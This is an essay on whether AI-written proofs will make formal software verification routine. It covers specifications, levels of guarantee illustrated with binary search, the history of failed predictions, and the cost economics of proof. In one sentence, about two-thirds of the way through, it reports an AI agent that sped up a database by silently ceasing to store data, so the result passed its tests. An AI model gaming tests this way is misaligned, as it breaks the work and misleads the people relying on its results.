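# Will formal verification become the default as AI writes most software?

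## What a software proof is and how much it can guarantee

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a precisely stated property, with a machine checking every step. Unlike a test, which shows how the program behaves only on the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input and state within its statement, including cases nobody thought of. Researchers began building tools for such proofs in the 1960s, but writing the proofs took specialists months or years, and most software has never had one.

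AI systems now write a large part of new code. The toolmaker JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). The developers reported that AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision, had fully written about 47% of their code in the previous month. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The direction is clear, although both figures are self-reported and the averages for JetBrains' three answer categories add up to 112% because the survey asked for broad ranges.

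AI systems can also write the proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification startup Theorem reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) attributes the new interest in verification mainly to AI coding agents, which write programs that people do not fully understand but also make those programs easier to verify.

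The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream of software engineering. Less than a year later, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that it already had. Keles also wants programmers to drop the phrase "formally verified software", because people mean very different things by it, and to say instead which properties of which program have been verified. A program proved never to crash, for example, may still give wrong answers. Any forecast about verification therefore depends on which properties are proved.

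### One program, its specification and its proof

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating with what is left. Here `a` is an array, a row of `n` memory cells numbered from 0 to `n − 1`, and `k` is the value to find. `lo` and `hi` mark the ends of the range still being searched.

```
search(a, k):
    lo = 0
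    hi = n − 1
    while lo ≤ hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) / 2, rounded to a whole number
        if a[mid] < k:   lo = mid + 1
        elif a[mid] > k: hi = mid − 1
        else:            return mid
    return −1
```

A specification is the precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. For this program it has two parts:

```
before:  a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever 0 ≤ i ≤ j < n
after:   if the result r is −1, then a[i] ≠ k for every i with 0 ≤ i < n;
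         otherwise 0 ≤ r < n and a[r] = k
```

The "before" line is a precondition, which whoever calls the program must meet (the array must be in order). The "after" lines are a postcondition, which the program must then satisfy. In a language such as Dafny, the programmer writes these conditions as part of the program and a tool proves that the code meets them, as Dafny's guide explains. A programmer could put the same information in comments, but comments become outdated when somebody changes the code.

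The loop is the hard part of the proof because the number of passes depends on the input, so nobody can follow it pass by pass. The usual solution is an invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. A suitable invariant here is that any cell containing `k` lies between `lo` and `hi`, inclusive.

At the start, `lo` and `hi` span the whole array, so the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds at the beginning of some pass and `a[mid] < k`. Because the array is sorted, every cell up to and including `mid` holds a value smaller than `k`, so moving `lo` to `mid + 1` discards only cells that could not have been the answer. The case `a[mid] > k` is symmetric. If the loop ends because `lo` has passed `hi`, no cells remain between them, so by the invariant `k` is not in the array and `−1` is correct. If the program returns `mid`, both comparisons have failed,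 so `a[mid]` must equal `k`.

Finding an invariant usually takes some trial and error. *Binary Search*, a tutorial for the verification tool Viper, first tries `low < high`. This condition holds until the last pass of its loop and then fails, so the tutorial weakens it to `low ≤ high`. The tool still rejects the postcondition, and the tutorial then uses a concrete run to work out what the search has already ruled out.

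### Finding a proof and checking it

A proof assistant is software in which people, and now AI systems, write arguments like the one above in a formal language that a machine can check. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. Each contains a small program, called the proof checker or kernel, that accepts or rejects each proof.

Checking a proof is a much narrower task than finding one. Suppose a proof concludes `a[i] < k` from `a[i] ≤ a[mid]` and `a[mid] < k`. The checker confirms that one of its rules permits this step, then traces each premise back to its justification. If the proof takes `a[i] ≤ a[mid]` from the ordering of the array, an earlier line must establish that `i ≤ mid`, or the checker rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on who chose the invariant or why.

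So a proof can come from a mathematician, a search program or a language model that guesses. If the model invents a bad step, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, which is a large part of why Kleppmann thinks proofs suit language models. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is a first-hand account of using Claude to prove one stage of CertiRocq correct. CertiRocq is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form closer to what the machine runs. Claude wrote proof text, ran the checker, read the errors and tried again, sometimes for many hours unattended. The author told it what to prove next and gave hints in English when it got stuck, but wrote none of the proof. After about four days the checker had accepted some 7,800 lines. The same author had earlier spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand.

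An accepted proof establishes only that the theorem follows from its definitions and axioms (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). Whether the theorem means anything for a real program depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. This includes the specification, the checker, and the formal models of the programming language, the machine and its surroundings.

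The environment model describes the processor, operating system and inputs, and its assumptions can be very specific. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers complete runs of a program under Linux on an ordinary PC-type processor. The theorem assumes one particular processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the process. It is a machine-code proof, meaning that it covers the compiled instructions that run. Its trusted base therefore excludes the compiler, which a proof about source code would have to trust.

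The proof of binary search above also has a trusted base, which contains a mistake. The proof assumes that `lo`, `hi` and `mid` are integers of unlimited size, but most programs use integers of limited size.

### The levels of guarantee

"Correct" has no single meaning for software. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, someone has to choose between properties such as memory safety and first-in-first-out order, and decide whether a request for memory can fail. The properties that people commonly prove about programs can be roughly ordered from weakest to strongest, and binary search can illustrate most of them.

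**Type safety** is the lowest rung. Every operation receives values of the kind it works on:

```
at every step, lo, hi and mid are integers and
a is an array of values that can be compared with k
```

This rules out a call that passes a customer's name instead of the array, but it doesn't rule out starting with `hi = n` when `hi = n − 1` is needed, because `n` and `n − 1` are both integers.

**Memory safety** means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not:

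```
whenever the program reads a[e], 0 ≤ e < n
```

This rules out the `hi = n` mistake. With that mistake, a search for a value larger than everything in the array would raise `lo` to `n` and read `a[n]`, one cell past the end. A C program may continue with whatever is stored there, and attackers exploit such errors. Java, Go and Rust prevent the bad read, largely by checking array positions while the program runs and stopping it when one is out of range. C and C++ lack this protection. JetBrains also found that C and C++ developers use coding agents the least and still write 38% of their code entirely by hand.

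A program that halts on a bad array position is memory-safe, which is small comfort to anyone whose server has just gone down. **Crash-freedom** closes that gap. It requires that the program never fails with a memory error, a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code) or an abnormal exit. Tools that prove it for source code generally prove the absence of arithmetic overflow as well. For 32-bit integers that second property is:

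```
every intermediate result x satisfies −2³¹ ≤ x ≤ 2³¹ − 1
```

The program above violates it in the line that computes `mid`. If the array has 1.5 billion cells and the value being searched for is in the upper half, then after one pass `lo` is 750,000,000 and `hi` is 1,499,999,999. Their sum, 2,249,999,999, exceeds the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, so it wraps round to a negative number. Half of that is still negative, and the program tries to read cell number −1,022,483,648.

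Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the binary search he had written for Java's standard library contained this bug for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program. The version in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* had it for two decades, although Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it. Bentley's proof assumed that the midpoint line computes the average of two numbers, as it does in mathematics. Arrays of a billion entries were impractical in the 1980s, so no test came near the failure. The bug breaks crash-freedom in Java, where it stops the program with an exception. In C it also breaks memory safety, because it leads to an out-of-bounds read with unpredictable results.

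The fix is to compute `lo + (hi − lo) / 2`. If `lo` and `hi` are both non-negative and below 2³¹, and `lo ≤ hi`, then `hi − lo` also lies between 0 and 2³¹, but `lo + hi` may not, as Lumetta (2018) explains in lecture slides. Bloch's original fix for C relied on an addition whose result the C standard leaves undefined when it overflows. A reader pointed this out, and Bloch corrected it in 2008. Dafny avoids the overflow by computing with integers of unlimited size, according to the tutorial from LEAP at Chapman. The proof therefore doesn't cover 32-bit integers, and a programmer who copies the verified algorithm into Java code that uses them brings the bug back.

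Crash-freedom allows nearly everything a user would recognise as a wrong answer. If the `<` and the `>` in the program are swapped, it discards the wrong half each time and reports that values are missing when they are there, but it never crashes. The single line `return −1` is crash-free too. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), by security researchers at Anthropic, studies bugs of this kind, in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work. It observes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

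The proofs for 123 libraries belong at this level. They cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on many generated inputs to try to make it fail, and an entry point is a small program that feeds those inputs to one part of a library. The theorems state that each entry point exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, when run on a modelled computer with inputs under 64 megabytes.

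**Termination** needs its own argument, because a loop that runs for ever need not crash. The standard method is to name a quantity that every pass makes smaller and that cannot shrink for ever:

```
after each pass that continues, hi − lo is smaller than before,
and the loop stops once hi − lo is below 0
```

This rules out another common mistake, writing `lo = mid` instead of `lo = mid + 1`. When one cell is left and `a[mid] < k`, that assignment leaves `lo` unchanged, so the search never ends. The version with swapped comparisons still passes because it terminates, even though its answer is wrong.

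**Functional correctness** means that the program's results are exactly those its specification requires. For binary search, this is the "before" and "after" statement given earlier, and it finally rules out the swapped comparisons. A proof of functional correctness may or may not also show that the program terminates. If it doesn't, it covers only the runs that finish.

Even here, bugs can remain in behavior that the specification leaves open. If `k` occurs several times, the program may return any of its positions, so a caller who needs the first one can get a wrong result from a correct program. A plain scan from the first cell to the last also meets the specification, though on a billion cells it may take a billion steps where binary search takes about thirty. Specifications can also be weaker than they look. For example, a teaching example for the Java tool OpenJML requires the program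 to return a valid position when the value is present, but doesn't require the value to be at that position.

The highest rung has **whole-system properties** such as secrecy and constant running time. These differ in logical form from everything below them, because they compare runs with one another:

```
for all keys k1 and k2, search(a, k1) takes as long as search(a, k2)
```

The time a binary search takes depends on the key it is looking for. A key in the middle of the array is found after one pass, and other keys take up to thirty or so. If the key is secret, anyone who can time the search precisely enough learns something about it, and a proof that covers only the results would not rule this out. In late 2023 a flaw of this kind came to light in the reference code for Kyber, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance'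 Cryptography* (2026) recounts the episode and adds that the firm found the same flaw in its own implementation. A proof of constant running time would have ruled out the Kyber flaw, but it would not rule out a stray line that writes the key to a log file. Ruling that out takes a proof that nothing an outsider can observe reveals the key.

### How much work each level takes

In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Verification tools therefore trade automation against generality. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, describes a spectrum from fully automatic methods, which handle limited properties of limited programs, to proof assistants, which can express any property in mathematics but leave the proving to the user.

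| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Type safety | Automatic in languages such as Java, Go and Rust: the compiler does nearly all of it |
| Memory safety | Automatic in the same languages outside specially marked code; C and C++ need a separate proof |
| Crash-freedom | Solvers do much of the work, after programmers add preconditions and some invariants |
| Termination | Tools guess simple shrinking quantities; programmers supply the others |
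| Functional correctness | A specification for each program, with annotations for small programs and long proofs for large ones |
| Secrecy, constant running time | Specialised tools or long proofs, with a model of what an attacker can observe |

Annotations are lines that a programmer adds to help a tool verify a program, and often very few are enough. Dafny uses a solver, which searches automatically for proofs in restricted kinds of logic. In an example from the Dafny project, the solver cannot verify a short loop that computes a whole-number square root until somebody adds one invariant, `r*r ≤ N`. When the same team removed every annotation from 326 existing Dafny programs but kept the specifications, the solver still proved all but 83 of them. The programs were stand-alone files from the code-sharing site GitHub, so the figure is a guide to small programs only. According to course notes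 from the University of Maryland, Dafny picks the shrinking quantity `hi − lo` for binary search without help.

Preconditions also add work, because every call has to be checked against them. SPARK is a dialect of the Ada language for critical software, and its checking tool can prove that a program has no run-time errors. According to AdaCore, the company behind SPARK, programmers may have to state conditions for such a proof, such as that an input lies within a certain range, and the tool then checks them at every call. If binary search has the precondition that the array has at most 2³⁰ cells, even the faulty midpoint line is provably safe, but the proof then has to show that every caller passes a small enough array. *Binary Search, SPARK/Ada version*, by Marché, gives a machine-checked version that accounts for arithmetic overflow, so a tool that models machine integers can catch the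 bug that Bentley's proof missed.

AdaCore and the defence and aerospace company Thales used this kind of experience to write guidance for companies. *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK* lists their five levels in rising order of cost and benefit: stone (valid SPARK code), bronze (no use of uninitialised data), silver (no run-time errors), gold (key properties) and platinum (full functional correctness). Gold covers selected facts about what a program is meant to do, such as changing state only in permitted ways, without specifying every result. It has no exact counterpart on the ladder above. The guidance treats the four levels below platinum as the relevant ones for companies adopting verification.

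Full functional proofs of large programs have taken far more work. seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C code as of 2009, and its proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years. Kleppmann calculates that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of the program. AI may save the most work on proofs like these, as the four days spent on CertiRocq suggest, but making proofs easier to write does not by itself produce the specifications.

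### Three strengths of the forecast

Verification is the default when software ships with a checked proof of stated properties unless someone decides otherwise. This definition leaves open which properties and which software. Kleppmann's word, "mainstream", is even vaguer and could describe at least three different forecasts.

The most modest possibility is that crash-freedom proofs become normal for widely shared libraries, such as those that thousands of programs use to read images, unpack files or handle network traffic. The property to prove is the same for every program, namely that it exits normally and touches no memory it should not. Proving that an image library does not crash therefore doesn't require working out what the library is for, although somebody still has to choose the entry points and model the machine. One proof can also serve everybody who uses the library, as long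 as they run the same code under the same assumptions. The work by Anthropic and Theorem attempts this kind of proof, within bounds on inputs and environment.

A stronger forecast is that functional proofs will become normal for critical components such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. Each component needs its own specification, but that specification is often fairly stable and many people depend on it. Besides seL4, precedents include CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that compilation preserves the meaning of programs, and verified cryptography, which Tolmach and Klaus note already runs in the Linux kernel. If the forecast is right, such proofs will stop being research achievements and teams will be expected to have them.

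The strongest forecast is that most software, including payroll systems and booking sites, will have functional proofs. Kleppmann finds it exciting to imagine people stating the properties they want while AI writes both the code and the proof. They would have no more need to read the code than programmers now have to read a compiler's output. Each program would need a specification written, or at least approved, by someone who knows what the program is for. Keles doubts that such a specification is always possible. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple interface that mathematics can describe, and a user interface to the seat, which has guidelines and customer demands but no formula. It is still possible to prove particular facts about a user interface.

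## Why earlier predictions of routine program proof failed

Computer scientists have been predicting routine program proof for more than sixty years. John McCarthy, who invented the programming language Lisp, traced the idea of replacing debugging with machine-checked proofs to his own 1960 paper (McCarthy 1981). He argued for it in a talk called *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, which he last gave in 1962 and which survives in a text from 1985. He said that trying a program on examples is like verifying a theorem by substituting numbers, and he called the fact that programmers work this way "a mathematical disgrace".

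McCarthy made the forecast in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, a 1962 conference paper that he reissued in 1996: "It should be possible almost to eliminate debugging." Programmers would prove that a program meets its specification, and another program would check the proof. He expected such proofs to become easy to write because a computer will do far more work than a person to check each step, so the steps can be bigger.

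*Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) generalized the method used above for binary search, attaching statements to points throughout the program. Floyd noticed that a machine could fill in most of these statements. The programmer would supply those at the entrances and one in each innermost loop, and a theorem prover would do the rest. This offered "the possibility of automatic verification of programs". Dafny works roughly this way today.

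Tony Hoare, who turned Floyd's method into a small set of logical rules in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), was more guarded. He wrote that proofs of nontrivial programs would not spread until much stronger techniques existed, and that even then they would not be easy. But because testing often took more than half the time spent on a project and errors were getting more expensive, he argued that "the practical advantages of program proving will eventually outweigh the difficulties". He gave no date, but in *Retrospective* (2009) he recalled that he had not expected wide industrial use before he retired in 1999.

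In 2003 Hoare set computing researchers the grand challenge of building a "verifying compiler" that would use automated reasoning to check each program against the conditions its programmers had written into it. Compilers in everyday use still check only properties such as type safety and, in some languages, memory safety.

### The argument that nobody would read the proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that verification was "bound to fail". Their argument starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A written proof settles little by itself. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. Belief grows and errors come to light because colleagues listen to a proof, referees read it, and others restate it in their own terms,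 generalise it and use it in their own work.

A program proof gets none of this attention, because it is very long and contains no interesting ideas. Nobody would explain one to a friend. De Millo and colleagues argued that if nobody read the proof, a programmer could only accept it "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or reject it.

Their other objections depend less on the comparison with mathematics. Real specifications are long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications can be as large as the system itself, and change daily or even hourly. A one-line change can wreck a program, so they saw no reason to think that a proof of one version would help with the next. They also argued that logic can't verify the step from what people want to a formal statement of it.

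The journal printed several pages of letters that November, under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected to having the correctness of a theorem "decided by a general election". W. D. Maurer of George Washington University wrote the most thorough reply. He pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces. People trust the compiler, and he argued that they could learn to trust a verification tool too. He added that changing one subroutine does not destroy the whole proof, since the proofs of the unchanged subroutines still stand.

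De Millo and colleagues had observed that nobody had ever verified a business system that prints real cheques. Maurer offered to verify a two-page program for about $10,000, but conceded that this was not cost-effective. In their response, De Millo and colleagues asked for objective evidence that proof worked even as well as casual testing, and said they had seen only testimonials from people in the field.

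The claim that program proofs would lack readers has held up poorly, because a proof checker goes through every line, however dull. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) cited hardware components, an optimising compiler and parts of operating systems that had been verified. They also described a shortage of readers in mathematics. Thomas Hales had used extensive computer calculation to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After three years the referees believed the proof but could not check all of it, so Hales started a project to have a machine check it.

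The objections about specifications, change and cost have held up much better. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, rejected the conclusions of De Millo and colleagues and of the philosopher James Fetzer, who had argued in 1988 that mathematics cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do. But McCarthy accepted that verification was still not widely used commercially after almost thirty years. He blamed proof systems that were too hard to use and the lack of good ways to write specifications, especially for programs that interact with the outside world. He then made another prediction, that many software contracts would one day require machine-aided proof of at least some of the specification.

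In one of the 1979 letters, Richard Hill, a software user at the market research company A.C. Nielsen, wrote that he could not recall a single case in ten years in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. He said he would rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17% of the time spent on maintaining and enhancing programs, while enhancements for users took 40%.

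### How software became reliable anyway

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Hoare recalled that researchers had expected errors to severely limit the size of software. By crude estimates, professional programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines, yet telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines. Software errors explained only about ten of the several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers.

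His answer was ordinary engineering. Experienced colleagues reviewed designs before anyone wrote code. Companies ran large suites of tests after every round of changes and kept removing errors from products already in use. Programmers also over-engineered, for example by checking data that should already have been right and making failed systems restart quickly. In some embedded systems, programs that checked for implausible records and reset them to safe values raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

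Testing works surprisingly well, given that tests exercise only a tiny share of the possible paths through a large program. Hoare conjectured that some bugs cause failures right away, so programmers soon find and fix them, while a far larger number hardly ever cause failures. People use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways, so early tests and early use expose most of the bugs that anybody will encounter.

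He supported this with rough arithmetic. If people find a hundred new errors a year in a mature system, and each is so unlikely that it would not recur for five thousand years, the code must contain about half a million such errors. Correcting each one as it turned up would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by a fifth, even if no correction introduced a new error. Hoare concluded that, after a certain point, both supplier and customer are better off leaving such errors alone.

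Proof played a small direct role in making software reliable, although Hoare credited research on it with shaping the way people program, for example through types and structured programming, which replaces arbitrary jumps with loops and conditions. The Surfing Complexity post *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) faults Hoare for leaving out the people who keep systems running, and notes that his paper uses the word "operator" only in the phrase "operator error". The criticism is fair, and it further weakens the case for proof, because bugs are even easier to tolerate if operators catch failures before they do much harm.

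Hoare's arithmetic doesn't hold when software has attackers. An error that occurs by chance once in five thousand years is harmless in practice, but an attacker who finds the input that triggers it can exploit it repeatedly. Hoare acknowledged in 2009 that no reasonable test strategy could remove the flaws that hackers exploit. He had long supposed that a fatal accident and an expensive lawsuit would persuade companies to adopt verification. But when a software error destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in 1996, managers called for more testing. The software industry finally became interested in verification because of hacking, which cost an estimated $4 billion for each worldwide disruption.

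In the same article, Hoare withdrew part of his original position. He wrote that he had been "spectacularly wrong" to expect testing to become less effective as programs grew, and that his basic mistake was to treat proof and testing as opposed when each supports the other. In a blog post titled *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, the computer scientist John Regehr found that programmers widely used lighter tools that automatically detect shallow errors, but that full correctness proofs had not entered mainstream practice. For security, he saw no better way to escape the cycle of releasing software and patching it later than to prove security properties.

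### What the successes cost and where proof took hold

Proving seL4's 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years, which shows how large Hoare's "difficulties" remained even with good tools. De Millo and colleagues had imagined 20,000 lines of proof for a 300-line program, or 67 lines of proof per line of code. seL4 needed about a third as many per line, which was still far too many for ordinary software. At seL4's pace, proving ten million lines of code would take some 23,000 person-years, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

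In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues on the seL4 team estimate that verifying the kernel cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering of embedded software, but less than full high-assurance certification, the most demanding kind of official approval. As the team added security properties and verified components around the kernel, the project's proofs grew to more than 600,000 lines. The other landmark, the CompCert compiler, also took specialists years of work, and it became a commercial product.

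These two comparisons help explain where proof took hold. Proof cost five times as much as ordinary testing, but it could save money for a company that already had to pay for the strictest certification.

Aviation is the clearest case. Airbus has used proof tools on flight-control software, and Boeing flew an uncrewed version of its Little Bird helicopter with the seL4 kernel in the mission computer. Klein and colleagues report that professional attackers were given full control of a Linux system running on the kernel and could not break out of it to affect the rest of the helicopter. The same attackers had succeeded against the original versions of the test vehicles.

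Chipmakers began proving arithmetic circuits correct after 1994, when a division error in Intel's Pentium processor led to an expensive replacement programme. Chips are hard to correct once sold. In cryptography, researchers have verified part of the widely used OpenSSL library, and Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* cites HACL*, a verified library fast enough for practical use. Amazon's cloud business translates its customers' access policies into logic and uses a solver to check, for example, whether a stranger could read their files.

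In all four fields, what must be proved is unusually easy to state. Mathematics already defines division, a published standard defines an encryption scheme, and an access policy is written in a small, special-purpose language. The verified parts of an aircraft's software are a small share of the whole, and their requirements change slowly. The French railway's payroll, by contrast, had no short or stable specification. Failure in the four fields is also expensive for somebody who can pay for a proof, such as a chipmaker facing a recall or a cloud provider whose customers might leave.

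Even successful proofs have been hard to build on. Galois, a verification company, describes verified systems as "still rare, expensive, and mostly isolated from one another". Researchers have written dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C and related models, so proofs that rely on different ones often cannot be combined.

### Which obstacles cheap proofs remove

Better proof tools were not enough to make the earlier predictions come true. Hoare estimated in 2009 that faster computers and better algorithms had together improved automated proof about a trillion-fold since 1969. Verification researchers found the tools worthwhile by then, but most programmers still did not use them. The improvement was mainly in work that machines already did, and people still had to find the invariants and plan the long proofs. AI systems now do much of that human work, which makes the present forecast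 stronger than the earlier ones, but they do much less to address the other reasons those predictions failed.

| Cause of failure | How it showed | Do cheap AI proofs remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof labour | About 20 person-years for seL4's 8,700 lines | Yes, wherever AI can find the proof |
| Scarce experts | A few hundred people able to write such proofs, by Kleppmann's guess | Mostly; somebody must still understand what the theorem says |
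| Changing code | Systems whose requirements change daily or hourly | Partly: AI can repair the proof, but people must decide what the new version should do |
| Missing specifications | More than 3,000 pay rates in one payroll | No |
| Tolerable bugs | Errors that would not recur for five thousand years | Partly: a cheap proof can be worth having against rarer bugs, especially those that attackers could use |
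| Adequate testing | Telephone exchanges running reliably on tens of millions of unproved lines | No, where ordinary use is the only danger |

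## The economic argument that cheap proofs will make verification routine

Kleppmann published his forecast in December 2025, and it rests on a comparison of costs. For most systems, he wrote, eliminating bugs by proof would cost more than the bugs themselves. He gave three reasons why this was about to change:

- AI will make proofs vastly cheaper. A specialist still had to guide the work in 2025, but he could imagine full automation within a few years.
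- AI-written code needs assurance that doesn't depend on people reading it. In Kleppmann's newsletter post *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, he adds that careful review by hand uses up most of the time AI saves.
- Language models produce plausible nonsense, but a proof checker rejects false proofs.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a more general condition for automating a task safely. AI must do the task for less than the human wage, and people must be able to check the outcome cheaply enough. They don't need to understand how the AI works. In Kleppmann's version, the proof checker does most of the checking, and people only have to check the specification.

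Leo de Moura, who created Lean, predicts in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that verification will speed up software delivery, although it is usually seen as slowing development. Companies now spend months testing machine-learning code for new hardware. He expects that to shrink to hours once AI writes the code and proves it correct in one pass, though this figure is a projection.

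De Moura also expects verified open-source components to accumulate as a "permanent public good". Anyone could build on them, audit the proofs, or replace the code while keeping the guarantee. He has a stake in this, since he wants people to build them in Lean.

The best evidence that proofs can speed up development comes from lean-zip, a rewrite of the compression library zlib in Lean. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude write it. Claude proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for any input under one gigabyte. AI agents then kept changing the program to make it faster, and each change was accepted only once the proof worked again.

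*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports one benchmark in which lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation. Other libraries were faster than both, and lean-zip used more memory.

Tests alone give agents more room to go wrong. Lorica describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed the tests. Requiring a proof that the database keeps its data would have prevented this, but only if somebody had thought to specify that requirement. Even a program that didn't shrink the data at all could satisfy the lean-zip theorem, so benchmarks still have to measure size and speed.

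### The forecast a year later

Kleppmann's prediction about the cost of proofs has held up well. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account of the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the agent completed many complex proof steps but needed an expert to act as "project manager". Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes the models of late 2025 as a step change. He had worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then turned to fuzzing because proofs would not scale.

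By November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind had written over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*). Line counts show how much proof AI can produce, but they don't measure the value of the theorems.

Mathematics offers a rough idea of the time saved. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John D. Cook estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page paper from OpenAI. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. Cook assumes 40 hours for each textbook page, an old rule of thumb, and 20 times as much effort for research. His estimate could therefore be far off, but the saving would still be enormous.

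It is less clear that verification has become mainstream. Keles points to the growing number of verification startups and to the makers of leading coding tools, who now talk about formal verification. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* names Harmonic, Theorem, Axiom Math and &Truth as companies that offer it. But Lorica, writing in the same month as Keles, thinks most engineering teams are not ready to verify whole applications and should start by using the tools to find bugs. Interest has clearly become mainstream, but neither Keles nor Lorica offers evidence that most software, or even most critical software, now ships with a proof.

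### When a proof is worth its cost

Kleppmann's comparison can be made more exact. A proof is worth having when

```
S + P + U < r × L
```

where, over the period in which the program is in use:

- `S` is the cost of writing the specification and checking that it states what people want
- `P` is the cost of finding the proof
- `U` is upkeep, the cost of updating the specification and the proof when the program changes
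- `L` is the expected loss from bugs that remain after testing and review
- `r` is the share of that loss that the proved property would prevent

Suppose a company maintains a 900-line component that reads customers' files. A proof by hand would take about two person-years at seL4's pace, or $400,000 at $200,000 a year. The other figures are invented. The specification costs $60,000 and five years of upkeep cost $40,000, so the total is $500,000. After testing, the component still has a 4% chance each year of a failure that costs $1.5 million, so the expected loss over five years is $300,000. If the proof would prevent two thirds of that loss, it is worth $200,000, which is less than it costs, and the company should not buy it.

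Now suppose AI finds the proof for $10,000. The total falls to $110,000, and the proof becomes worthwhile. That $10,000 would buy 200 million output tokens (words or parts of words) from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which costs $50 per million according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

De Moura's faster delivery and Kleppmann's saved review time would add to the gains on the right-hand side. So would finding bugs during the work, even if nobody finishes the proof. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to apply formal verification tools to one of the company's software kits. A few prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that addressed bugs, according to Lorica.

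### How much free proofs can save

Even if the proof in this example were free, the company would still pay $100,000 for specification and upkeep. If verifying a component would prevent less than that in losses, it would not be worth the money, however cheap proofs became.

In general, if proof makes up a share `p` of the total cost and becomes free, the total falls by a factor of `1 / (1 − p)`. At 80%, as in the example, it falls fivefold, and everything that remains is specification, checking and upkeep. The result depends heavily on the share:

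| Proof's share of total cost | Total falls by, if proof costs a tenth as much | Total falls by, if proof is free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Nobody knows what share of verification work is proof for software in general, but line counts give a rough idea. Donaldson reports that CompCert had 42,000 lines, of which 32,000 were proof, 6,000 were the compiler and about 4,000 defined the meaning of the languages involved. Excluding the compiler, which somebody would have had to write anyway, proof makes up 89% of the lines. If every line took equal effort, eliminating the work of writing proofs would cut the work added by verification about ninefold.

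But a line of specification can take far more effort than a line of proof. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a mathematical theorem in Lean, expert mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate theorem, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, say that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered. If so, proof took a smaller share of the effort than the line counts suggest.

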